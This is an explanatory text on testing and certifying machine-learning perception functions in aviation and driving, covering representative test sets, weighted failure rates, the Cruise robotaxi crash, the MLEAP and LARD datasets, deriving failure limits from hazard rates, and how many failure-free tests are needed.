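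A test set that covers every pair of conditions does not give the failure rate in service. If a set has 32 approaches, eight in each of four visibility bands, a function that fails all eight in the lowest band and passes the rest has failed 25% of its tests. If one real approach in 200 has such poor visibility, the function would fail about 0.5% of the time in service. If the eight failures were instead in a band that accounts for 90% of real approaches, it would fail 90% of the time. The failure rate in the test is 25% in both cases because the test designer chose how often each band appeared.

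A perfect score would not be conclusive either, because those 32 approaches are about 0.003% of the combinations and each value stands for a range in which the test tried only a few points. Menzel and colleagues say that combinatorial methods generate test cases systematically but do not show how much coverage is meaningful. Covering pairs belongs in a test programme because it can find certain faults with few tests.

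### The scenario on no list

Coverage also accounts only for the parameters that someone thought to list. The worst scenario may depend on a parameter that nobody listed, in which case no combination of the listed values will produce it.

The car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function as designed is not good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Developers can change the system to handle known unsafe scenarios, or exclude those scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD). Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to deal with because nobody can count them. The aim is to make both groups small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and developers do not have to prove that no unknown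 unsafe scenarios remain. UL Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* notes that the standard covers operation as well as design and testing.

A collision in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 is an example of such a scenario. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

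After the light turned green, a woman crossed on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the taxi, which struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. The taxi stopped, and a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, gives the same sequence of collision, stop and dragging in its consent order with the company.

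The taxi pulled over because its software had wrongly registered a side impact and its designers regarded the roadside as a safer place to stop. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, Exponent also found that the taxi had failed to detect the woman's location and had misjudged its own. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses. Koopman warns that Cruise paid for both investigations and that the technical report is heavily redacted in places, so it probably shows the company in a favourable light.

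Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", so they presumably would not have put it on a list of tests. They were right in the sense that no list could include every way a person might end up under a car. But a functional scenario such as "the car has hit a person, and its sensors have lost track of them" is easy to write and would have covered this accident and many others. Whether an event counts as unforeseeable can therefore depend on how broadly the scenarios are described.

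Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

One reply to the objection is to learn from the field. After the collision, Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the collision detection subsystem could make a vehicle try to move to the side of the road after a crash. The collision had turned an unknown unsafe scenario into a known one that engineers could correct. This only works after something has gone wrong, and it depends on companies reporting honestly. The day after the collision, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the dragging, but the written report it filed later that day omitted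 it. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits later that month partly because the state believed the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met.

Outside experts can also challenge the list before anyone gets hurt. Koopman advises that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. People who did not build the system have less reason to dismiss an awkward case, and they may have seen things the developers have not. For the runway finder, these experts could include pilots from snowy regions and airport staff who repaint the markings. An automated search for failures can then try combinations that none of them would suggest.

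The remaining option is to narrow the ODD, which, unlike adding scenarios to a list, can exclude scenarios nobody has thought of. For example, keeping the runway finder from operating at night excludes every night scenario. A narrower domain would have helped Cruise less, because a person can step into the road on almost any city street. More cautious operating rules could have prevented the accident without anyone having to foresee it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the taxi would not have dragged the woman if it had waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving, or if Cruise had kept a safety driver on board.

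A safety driver removes much of the commercial reason for a driverless taxi, and a car that waits for instructions blocks the road. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stranded taxis that held up traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the decision to make the taxis pull over by themselves.

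## Building a test set that represents real use

Once engineers have a list of scenarios, they must decide how many times to test each one. Thirty approaches in thick fog may reveal a fault that thousands of sunny ones would not, but they show very little about how often the function will fail in a year of ordinary flying.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, distinguishes between complete and representative datasets. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its key characteristics occur about as often as they do in actual use. Developers are responsible for specifying what counts as sufficient coverage in their data requirements.

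Suppose a later version of the runway finder must also work at night and in low visibility. All its figures are again invented. Of the approaches it will be used for, 80% take place on clear days, 15% on clear nights and 5% in low visibility at any hour. These shares are a simple operational profile, a record of how often each condition occurs in real use.

A set of 3,000 test approaches with 1,000 in each condition is complete, at least for these three conditions, but it is not representative, because low visibility makes up a third of the tests and only a twentieth of the flying. A set with 2,400, 450 and 150 approaches would match the profile but could easily miss a rarer condition. If blowing snow occurs on one approach in 2,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing no approach with blowing snow. The testers would need a random sample of 200,000 to expect 100 such approaches.

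This is why one test set rarely has both properties. EASA's *MLEAP*, the summary of the same project, describes a necessary trade-off between them, because developers must include extra rare cases for a network to learn them. Testers face the same trade-off when they measure performance in those cases.

Some measures of variety are higher for unrepresentative data. One method reviewed in MLEAP uses Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the data in condition i. Three equal groups have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three groups, while the runway finder's real mix has only 0.88. A developer who maximises entropy will therefore collect equal amounts of data for each condition, which is good for coverage but gives the wrong proportions for estimating a failure rate.

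EASA wants the training data as well as the test data to have both properties. Nessler and colleagues think it is a mistake to require this of training data. They let developers fill a training set however they like, including with hand-picked cases, because even a perfectly representative one does not guarantee a good function. They are right as far as measuring performance is concerned, since only the test set has to reflect real use. EASA's wider requirement is still useful, because testers can use gaps in the training data to decide where to look for failures.

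### Choosing the cases

In a simple random sample, every approach in the intended use has the same chance of selection. The share of failures in the sample is therefore a direct estimate of the failure rate in service, and testers do not need to know the operational profile beforehand. Estimates for rare conditions are less precise because the sample includes few examples of them. About 150 of 3,000 random approaches would be in low visibility. If the function fails in 4% of those, testers should expect six failures but could easily see three or nine by chance.

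A stratified sample avoids this problem. The testers divide the intended use into groups, called strata, and choose how many approaches to draw from each. They can then test 1,000 low-visibility approaches instead of 150. They must still select approaches randomly within each group. If they picked only approaches in the thickest fog, the measured failure rate would probably be higher than the rate in low visibility generally.

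Testers can also pick cases because they look difficult. Like a set that covers every pair of conditions, such a sample is good for finding faults but doesn't give a failure rate. A perfect score would be reassuring only about those difficulties. Hard cases need a separate count because adding them to the random ones would make the function look worse than it is, by an amount that depends on how many hard cases the testers thought of.

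### The weighted failure rate

Suppose the testers run 1,000 approaches in each condition, with these results:

| Condition | Share of real approaches | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Clear night | 15% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Low visibility | 5% | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |

The function failed 46 times in 3,000 tests, or 1.53%. That would be the failure rate for an airline that made a third of its approaches in low visibility. To get the rate for the real mix, the testers multiply each condition's failure rate, pᵢ, by its share of real approaches, wᵢ, and add the results:

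Σ wᵢpᵢ = 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4.0% = 0.355%

The function should therefore fail about once in 280 approaches. The plain average is more than four times too high.

Repeating the test with fresh approaches would give a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. With nᵢ tests in each condition, it is the square root of Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ, which here is about 0.09 percentage points. This is only a rough guide when one of the failure counts is 1, and a safety claim needs a proper confidence bound.

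About three-quarters of the variance in the estimated overall failure rate comes from clear days, although the function failed only once on them. Clear days have so much weight that one more failure on them would have raised the overall rate from 0.355% to 0.435%. Testers who want a more precise overall rate should therefore run more clear-day approaches, even though the function handles these best.

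The standard error also does not account for errors in the operational profile. If low visibility actually accounts for 10% of approaches and clear days for 75%, the weighted rate is 0.55%. This differs from the earlier estimate by about twice the standard error. Running more tests would not reveal the difference, so testers need good weather and traffic records as much as good test cases.

The test report should list the low-visibility result separately, even if the weights are perfect. The overall failure rate is one in 280, but a crew approaching in low visibility faces a rate of one in 25. Low-visibility approaches also account for 56% of the expected failures, though they make up only 5% of all approaches. Pilots who can see the runway in clear weather may notice a wrong answer, but in fog they may have nothing to compare it with.

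An overall failure rate can also improve while performance in the most dangerous condition gets worse. Suppose a new version never fails on clear days, performs the same at night, and fails on 5% of low-visibility approaches instead of 4%. Its weighted failure rate falls to 0.325%. An airline that looked only at this rate would install an update that makes low-visibility landings riskier.

### What MLEAP learned about measuring data

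The MLEAP project studied how an applicant could demonstrate that data are complete and representative. According to EASA, it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with 1.475 million euros of EU funding. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, which makes software for checking AI, did the work for EASA. Their conclusions are not official policy.

For the part on data, the researchers reviewed more than 80 publications and chose methods to try. They tried them first on small practice datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on data for aviation functions. One function transcribes air traffic control speech, another finds dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, and a third helps drones avoid collisions.

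A data set can include every group of users but in the wrong proportions, as happened with the speech data. The researchers compared the speakers in about 75,800 recordings with the people who would use the system. The data got full marks for coverage because both women and men appeared. But the data failed on representativeness because women had made 25% of the recordings, while the researchers' reference figure for women in aviation was 4.9%.

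That reference figure is a poor match because it covers maintenance technicians as well as pilots and controllers. EASA's report also has a more useful breakdown by job. Women made 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to their share of pilots (about 5%), but 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, against a reference of about 20%. The imbalance therefore came from the controllers, and a tester could correct it by giving each woman controller's recording a weight of 0.4 and each man's about 1.6. The extra recordings of women would still be useful, because they provide more evidence about a group that would be smaller in a random sample.

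The researchers could not judge whether the mix of accents was representative, because they found no figures on how common each accent is in aviation. Checking whether a sample matches a population requires some knowledge of that population.

For the collision-avoidance data, the researchers divided the distance between two aircraft into four bands and gave the data full marks for having values in all of them. But their own count showed that 95% of the entries were in the band above 2,000 feet and none were between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. They blamed the bands, which they had chosen arbitrarily for the experiment, and concluded that experts should define such groups before anyone looks at the data. They also marked the data down because the groups for time to a possible collision were unequal in size, although there is no reason to expect real encounters to be spread evenly across those groups.

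The researchers judged the field immature. None of the methods they tried measured completeness or representativeness on its own, and their attempt with speech data converted into numerical features gave no useful results. They advise applicants to combine several methods, some based on the operational design domain before training and others on the trained network's behaviour afterwards. An applicant therefore has to supplement any tool's score with an explanation of why her groups are the right ones and where her reference figures come from, and the authority has to judge whether that explanation is convincing.

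### LARD, a public set of runway pictures

Cappi and colleagues wrote down the operating conditions for a real runway detector that uses the LARD dataset. LARD was created because researchers had no public collection of pictures of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set of 14,433 synthetic pictures of 32 runways. The test set has 2,221 synthetic pictures of 79 runways at airports that do not appear in the training set, and 103 real pictures from landing videos.

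The training set has about 450 pictures of each runway and the synthetic test set only 28. This difference is sensible because pictures of one runway share its markings and surroundings, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that thousands of them would have little independence from one another. A network that cannot recognise one unusual runway may fail on all of its pictures. For judging how the network copes with new runways, the 2,221 test pictures are therefore closer to 79 tests, one per runway, than to 2,221.

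Ducoffe and colleagues divided the real pictures into ordinary cases, difficult cases and pictures of five runways that also appear in the training set. They included this overlap deliberately, because if a network recognises a runway in synthetic pictures but not in real ones, the change from synthetic to real pictures is a likelier cause than the runway. There were only 103 real pictures because people had to mark the corners of each runway by hand. One more failure therefore changes the result by about a percentage point, so the set can expose a serious weakness but is too small to establish a low failure rate. The collection appears to have since grown to more than 1,800 real pictures.

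The synthetic pictures show only clear daylight. In the example above, night and low visibility account for 20% of approaches but 77% of expected failures. A test on these pictures would miss all of those failures.

The 2026 revision, LARD 2.0, is much larger, with about 110,000 synthetic pictures from five sources. For every runway and source, Bougacha and colleagues drew ten random aircraft positions in each of three distance bands. Every permitted position was equally likely, so the sample covers the conditions well but does not reflect how aircraft fly. At 6 kilometres from the runway, a position could be up to 3° to either side of the centreline, or about 314 metres. Half of the positions drawn at that distance would be more than 157 metres off, and airliners presumably stay much closer.

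The three distance bands also have the same number of pictures each, although they are 1,500, 2,000 and 2,220 metres long, from farthest to nearest. An aircraft flying at constant speed would spend 26%, 35% and 39% of its time in them, so a tester could weight the bands by those shares. Quiet runways also count as much as busy ones, and correcting that would require traffic figures.

Discarded pictures are harder to correct for. Bougacha and colleagues planned roughly 150,000 pictures and lost about a quarter of them, partly because some camera positions were inside a hillside and some runways had missing markings. They were right to remove broken pictures, but the losses were probably not random. Airports in hilly country are likely to have lost more pictures than others, and runways there may be difficult to find. Anyone who cleans a test set should count the pictures that remain in each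 condition.

### Leaks, wrong labels and reuse

A well-designed test set can still give a misleading result if near-copies of its pictures are in the training set, a problem researchers call leakage. If a developer shuffles all the runway camera's pictures and sets aside every fifth one for testing, almost every test picture will have a near-identical neighbour in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier. The network can then score well by memorising the landing approach.

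The main protection is to assign whole flights, or whole airports, to either the training set or the test set before training begins. A program can then search for near-identical pictures in both sets. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of their airports for testing, so no test runway appeared in training.

The intended use determines how strictly the test data should be separated from the training data. If an airline flies to only 20 airports and the network was trained on all of them, new flights to those airports are a fair test. Testing on other airports would be harder than real use, but the airline would need to do it before adding a destination.

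Training and test pictures can still have features in common even when they show different airports. Bougacha and colleagues trained one network only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on X-Plane pictures of unfamiliar airports but poorly on pictures from the other four sources, apparently because it had adapted to the way X-Plane draws runways. Testing only on X-Plane pictures would not have revealed this problem. Developers can check for it by keeping one source entirely out of training and measuring how far the score drops on pictures from that source.

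Test results can also be wrong because the recorded answers, called labels, are wrong. Suppose the labels for five of the 1,000 clear-day approaches put the runway in the wrong place, and the function finds the real runway each time. The testers would count six failures instead of one, and the weighted failure rate would rise from 0.355% to 0.755%. As a function improves, label errors may account for a larger share of its measured failures.

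Automatic labelling can multiply such mistakes. In LARD, someone marks the corners of a runway once, and software calculates where they appear in every picture. This saves a lot of work, but one wrong corner makes the label wrong in every picture of that end of the runway. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues trained a separate network on 500 hand-marked pictures to locate the corners. Any systematic error in that network would pass into the test labels.

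One check is to have two people label the same cases independently, but their raw agreement can be misleading. If two weld inspectors each marked one weld in 200 as faulty, completely at random, they would still agree on 99% of the welds, because both would call nearly every weld sound. Cohen's kappa, which the MLEAP researchers mention for comparing pairs of labellers, corrects for chance agreement and would give these two inspectors a score of about zero. It is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

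The testers should recheck a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. If they recheck only the failures, every correction will lower the failure rate, and they will never find cases where the function and the label are wrong in the same way.

Even when the labels are accurate, people can disagree about what should count as a correct answer. Bougacha and colleagues trained a network to report runways both inside the operational design domain and slightly outside it. They scored its output on a common scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms. The same output scored 0.87 when only the runways inside the domain counted as correct, and 0.97 when those just outside counted too. Developers should decide what counts as correct before the test, just as they should fix the permitted error in a reported position.

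Repeated use makes even a clean, well-labelled test set less reliable. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the runway finder, each with a true failure rate of 4% on low-visibility approaches, and test them all on the same 1,000 approaches. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the luckiest version will typically fail on about 2.8%. The developers will naturally keep that version and report its score, although it is no better than the others. Real versions tend to share errors, which narrows the gap between the reported and true failure rates, but developers can widen it by studying the failures and adjusting the network to fix them.

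To prevent this, someone outside the development team can hold the final test set and record each use, while the developers tune on other data. If the developers have already used the test set several times, that person can run the chosen version on a fresh sample. A clear drop in the score suggests that the earlier result was partly due to luck or to tuning on the test set.

### When real use changes

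A sound test result can become outdated. Suppose the airline opens routes to a foggy coast, so that 60% of approaches are on clear days, 10% on clear nights and 30% in low visibility. The weighted failure rate rises from 0.355% to 1.31%. The testers can calculate this without running new tests because they kept separate results for each condition.

New weights are not enough if the conditions have changed. The airline may fit a different camera, or airports may install brighter runway lights. The old figure of 0.5% for clear nights would then apply to equipment no longer in use, and the testers would need new night approaches. The labels can also go out of date. Bougacha and colleagues note that repainting can move a runway's markings several metres or more from their recorded position.

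The airline can watch for such changes by logging the conditions of each approach. With 5% of approaches in low visibility, it should expect about 100 in 2,000. That number would vary by about ten by chance, and somewhat more because bad weather comes in spells. A count of 160 would justify investigating. The airline should also test a fresh random sample from time to time, because the log can only show changes in the conditions it records. If the requirements for the whole system change after deployment, EASA's summary advises developers to go back to the definition of the application and repeat the evaluations.

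Introducing the function may change how crews fly. Those who used to divert in poor visibility may attempt a landing because they now have a runway finder. Earlier records would then understate the share of low-visibility approaches, where the function fails most often. Until the airline has records of its own, it would be prudent to assume a share well above 5%.

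## Setting the performance the function must reach

In its invented tests, the runway finder failed about once in 280 approaches across all conditions. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a failure, which the test results don't show. A developer who starts from the score might set the pass mark, the performance the function must reach, at one failure in 250. The function would then pass, but only because the developer knew the score when choosing the mark.

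Safety engineers work in the opposite direction. They start from a harmful event, decide how often it may happen, and work out how much of that allowance the AI function can use. Nessler and colleagues want companies to set minimum performance the same way. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that safety cases for automated driving often state safety requirements for the whole system without an argument linking them to the performance a perception component must achieve.

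### From a harmful event to a limit for the function

The seriousness of a failure depends on what else could catch it. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) lists the possible failures of a camera-based landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean was studying with the FAA. It rates wrong guidance without a warning as "major" when a pilot is flying in daylight and clear weather, because the pilot should notice and correct the path. It rates the same failure as "catastrophic" when the aircraft is landing itself, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. Guidance that disappears with a warning is only "minor" in both cases, provided there is another way to land.

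The runway finder needs separate limits for wrong and missing positions, although its tests counted both as failures. A missing position may require the crew to make a second attempt, while a wrong one can lead them towards a taxiway.

*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) defines information as hazardously misleading if the system presents it as available, its error exceeds a stated alert limit, and no effective warning reaches the user within a stated time. For the runway finder, this might mean a centreline more than 15 metres from the real one and no warning within two seconds. Both numbers should be based on how far off course an aircraft can be, and for how long, before the crew can no longer recover safely.

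The next decision is how often such an event may happen. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) cites FAA guidance for small aircraft that allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours and requires more serious failures to be rarer. Aviation engineers have traditionally applied such rates only to hardware, but Pai expects authorities to set them for learned components too, in addition to the usual development assurance levels.

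The rate also needs a unit. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) allows either a flight hour or one approach and landing. An approach suits the runway finder better because the function runs for only a few minutes per flight. If it runs for three minutes on each approach, one hazardous event in 10 million approaches equals one in 500,000 hours of use. Mistaking the per-approach figure for an hourly rate would understate the hourly rate by a factor of 20.

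The AI function cannot use the whole allowance, because other things can cause the same harm. On one of Daedalean's test flights, for example, incorrect data in the runway database made the guidance slightly inaccurate. Engineers divide the allowance with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the harmful event to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They assign a probability to the harmful event and work down to a target for the learned component, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains.

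Suppose the engineers have allowed for the other causes, and the authority will tolerate hazardous guidance from a wrong camera output once in 10 million approaches. The aircraft also has an independent check, a program from another supplier that looks for the runway with a second camera and warns the crew if the two positions disagree. It misses one wrong output in 1,000. Hazardous guidance requires both a wrong output and a check that misses it:

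P(hazardous guidance) = P(wrong output) × P(check misses it, given a wrong output)

10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³

The function may therefore give a wrong position at most once in 10,000 approaches. Without the check, the limit would be once in 10 million. If all its failures were wrong positions, the version that failed once in 280 approaches would exceed the 1-in-10,000 limit by a factor of about 35. Even on clear days, when it failed once in 1,000 tests, it would apparently exceed that limit by a factor of ten.

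### When the function and its check fail together

The calculation is correct only if the check still misses just 1 in 1,000 on the approaches where the function has gone wrong. The function and the check both use cameras, so fog that hides the runway from one will probably hide it from the other. Suppose the check misses 1 wrong output in 10 in fog. To keep hazardous guidance to one foggy approach in 10 million, the function may then fail on only one foggy approach in a million, which is a limit 100 times stricter in the condition where the function performs worst.

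Averaging the check's performance over all approaches hides much of this problem. Low visibility accounts for 5% of the runway finder's approaches. If the check misses 1 in 10 wrong outputs in low visibility and 1 in 1,000 elsewhere, its average miss rate over all approaches is about 1 in 170. But low visibility accounts for 56% of the function's expected failures, so the check would miss about 1 in 18 of the function's wrong outputs. Testers should therefore measure the check on cases where the function has failed.

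Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, rely much more heavily on independence. They wanted to show that a driverless freight train could meet a limit of one dangerous miss in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ an hour). They justify this limit partly by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. From published results, they conclude that every current image classifier misses at least 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their example.

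Their design pairs a neural network with a conventional image-processing program. If either reports an obstacle, the train treats it as real, so the pair fails only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.04², or 0.0016. The train carries three such pairs and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. With two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, the rate of dangerous misses is:

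(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the limit. Each of the six programs misses one obstacle in 25, but the combined system is calculated to miss only one in 244 million. Nearly all of that improvement comes from multiplying the error rates as if they were independent.

A different example, with invented figures, shows how fragile that is. Suppose 90% of obstacles appear in clear weather, where each program misses 1%, and 10% appear in fog, where each misses 31%. Each program's average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the programs' errors are independent within each kind of weather, all six will miss the same obstacle in fog about 0.09% of the time (0.31⁶). That gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses an hour, 74 times the limit, because the programs now tend to fail at the same times.

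Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera. They expect at least one channel to detect the problem, because fog produces a series of images without discernible shapes and snow produces white noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. Detection seems plausible for thick fog but less so for thin mist, which only makes the shapes in the image fainter.

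They also propose a statistical test of whether the network and the conventional program judge images similarly. For each image, the test identifies the pixels essential to each program's answer and checks whether the two sets are related. This is indirect evidence, since two programs can rely on different pixels and both miss a grey object on grey gravel. Counting the obstacles that both programs miss would be more direct. If each program misses 4% independently, testers should expect about 16 joint misses in 10,000 obstacles, so 100 would be clear evidence that the misses are not independent. The same count is impractical for all six programs, because if they missed obstacles independently, all six would miss the same one only once in 244 million.

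A better remedy is a check that does not depend on the same conditions. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The runway finder's check could compare the camera function's output with a satellite position and a map. Fog would not affect the satellite signal, but if the camera function and the check used the same runway database, an error in it could still make both wrong.

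### Why common scores mislead

Machine-learning developers rarely report the probability of hazardous guidance. For a detector that finds objects in images, they usually report average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The detector gives each reported object a confidence score, and lowering the minimum score generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all minimum scores, although an aircraft in service would normally use only one.

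These measures count harmless and dangerous errors the same. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two of the four objects in an image. Its recall is 0.5 whether it missed two parked cars far away or two pedestrians straight ahead. The paper proposes calculating recall separately according to how imminent a collision is, so that good results on distant objects cannot hide bad ones nearby. Similarly, if the runway finder reports a taxiway next to the runway as a runway, this counts as one false detection, the same as reporting a distant motorway that the crew would dismiss at once.

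Other researchers have tried to make the score reflect how dangerous each error is. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes methods that give nearby objects more weight, or that measure how far detection errors change the car's planned path, so that an error that leaves the path unchanged has little effect on the score. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a recall weighted by how dangerous each object is. A detector with few false alarms but low weighted recall might be acceptable on a quiet motorway, but not in a city where cars can approach from almost any direction.

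*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It uses formulas for safe driving to identify where an object could become involved in a collision, then lowers the score for each object the detector misses there. The score also depends on how long detection takes. *EPSM* (2025) traces this approach to earlier work on video surveillance, which either reduced the score for a late detection or set it to zero. In simulated scenarios, precision differed little between two results, at 0.50 and 0.43, but their safety scores were 0.47 and 0.19.

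Such scores help compare versions of a function, but a pass mark for certification must be based on the probability of a defined event, such as hazardous guidance during an approach.

That probability can be very different from the error rate per image. Suppose the runway finder processes 1,000 images on each approach and gets 0.1% of all images wrong. If the errors are scattered, there will be about one wrong image per approach, and a program that waits for several images to agree can discard it. If they are concentrated, the runway finder could be wrong throughout one approach in 1,000, which is ten times the permitted rate.

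Balduzzi and colleagues therefore include measures of time and distance among their targets. One is the probability that the system fails to detect a visible runway for more than a given number of seconds. Another is how far from the runway detection must begin.

### A worked example with twelve images

Pai derives such requirements for a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. A network detects the signs in camera images. The pilots are also watching for them, so the system is an extra layer of protection and its failure counts as minor. After dividing up the allowance for failures, Pai arrives at a limit of two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

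The network has about 1.2 seconds to detect a sign when the aircraft is taxiing at its top speed of 15.4 metres a second. The system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres for detection. The system uses twelve images, so it must process about ten a second.

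It issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least six of the twelve images, which means that seven misses are enough to cause a failure. If each image has the same probability *p* of a miss and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The failure probability reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.00005. If the misses are independent, the network can therefore miss one image in ten and still stay within the limit.

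Errors on successive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges, because the images show nearly the same scene. In the worst case, the network would miss all twelve images of one sign in ten and find every other sign. Its error rate per image would still be 0.1, but it would miss 500 times as many signs as the limit allows. Even a network that missed only one image in 1,000 could exceed the limit if those misses came from a few signs that it never recognised.

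Pai replies that the assumption of independence only sets the requirements, and that testers must check them on realistic image sequences. This defence is reasonable if the testers count missed signs as well as missed images, because a function can meet the requirement for images and still fail the one for signs. Pai also accepts that the requirements are too optimistic because the calculation leaves out false detections.

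### What counts as good enough

All these calculations start from a tolerable rate that someone has to choose. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) says this rate can come from an existing system, safety standards, or the views of experts and users. In practice, there are four main grounds for calling a function good enough, and they can lead to different pass marks.

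Aviation and railways mostly use an absolute rate, such as the freight train's one dangerous miss in 10 million hours. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) converts a permitted hourly failure rate like this into a requirement for a component, based on how often the system calls on it. For the second-highest safety level in the general industrial standard, the component may fail at most once in 40 million calls.

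The usual objection is that the number is arbitrary. One answer is to tie it to risks people already live with. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) mentions minimum endogenous mortality, a criterion that compares the risk from a new technology with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. That gives the number a basis, but someone must still decide how much extra risk is acceptable. An absolute rate can also rule out a function that is safer than what people use now. And a fixed rate per approach permits more accidents as traffic grows. If airlines used the runway finder on 20 million approaches a year, one hazardous event in 10 million would mean two a year.

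Requiring the new system to match the one it replaces avoids some of this arbitrariness. This suits a case like the Collins Aerospace network, because engineers can run the old algorithm on the same inputs. But the comparison needs a reliable failure rate for the old system, and it allows the new system to have the same weaknesses. If the old landing aid was poor in fog, a new one could be equally poor and still pass. The new system could also fail as often as the old one but in ways the crew have not learned to expect.

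Where a function takes over a person's task, such as driving or inspecting welds, the natural comparison is with a competent human. Average accident figures include tired and drunk drivers, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver. Comparing collision rates alone would also miss differences in how people and networks fail. A careful driver who had hit the woman in San Francisco would probably have realised that she might be under the car, and would not have started to pull over.

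The remaining ground is fewer harms overall, which people who work on automated driving call a positive risk balance. It has strong moral appeal because refusing a technology that would save lives on balance means more people die. The main objection concerns who bears the remaining risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year in a city, and that automated cars would change this to 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half, and many of those pedestrians would never have chosen to use the cars. An authority could prevent this by also requiring that no group be worse off, but it would then reject some changes that save lives overall.

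A positive risk balance is also hard to establish before the function enters service, because the balance depends on how people use the function. If crews with a runway finder stopped diverting in fog, they would fly more foggy approaches, and the number of accidents could rise even if each approach were safer than before.

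## How many passed tests are enough

The runway finder may report a wrong position on at most one approach in 10,000, a limit that is acceptable only if an independent check catches most of its mistakes. Suppose a new version gets 1,000 test approaches right in a row. A function that failed once in 1,000 approaches, ten times too often, would still have a 37% chance of passing them all. The testers need enough approaches that a function worse than the limit would very probably fail at least one.

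### Runs without a failure

Call the failure rate *p*. The function passes one approach with probability 1 − *p*, and if the approaches are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers decide how large a risk they will take of passing a function that fails just too often. This risk is α, and most testers set it at 5%. They then need enough approaches to satisfy:

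(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 approaches without a failure. One test aircraft flying ten approaches a day would need just over eight years to complete them.

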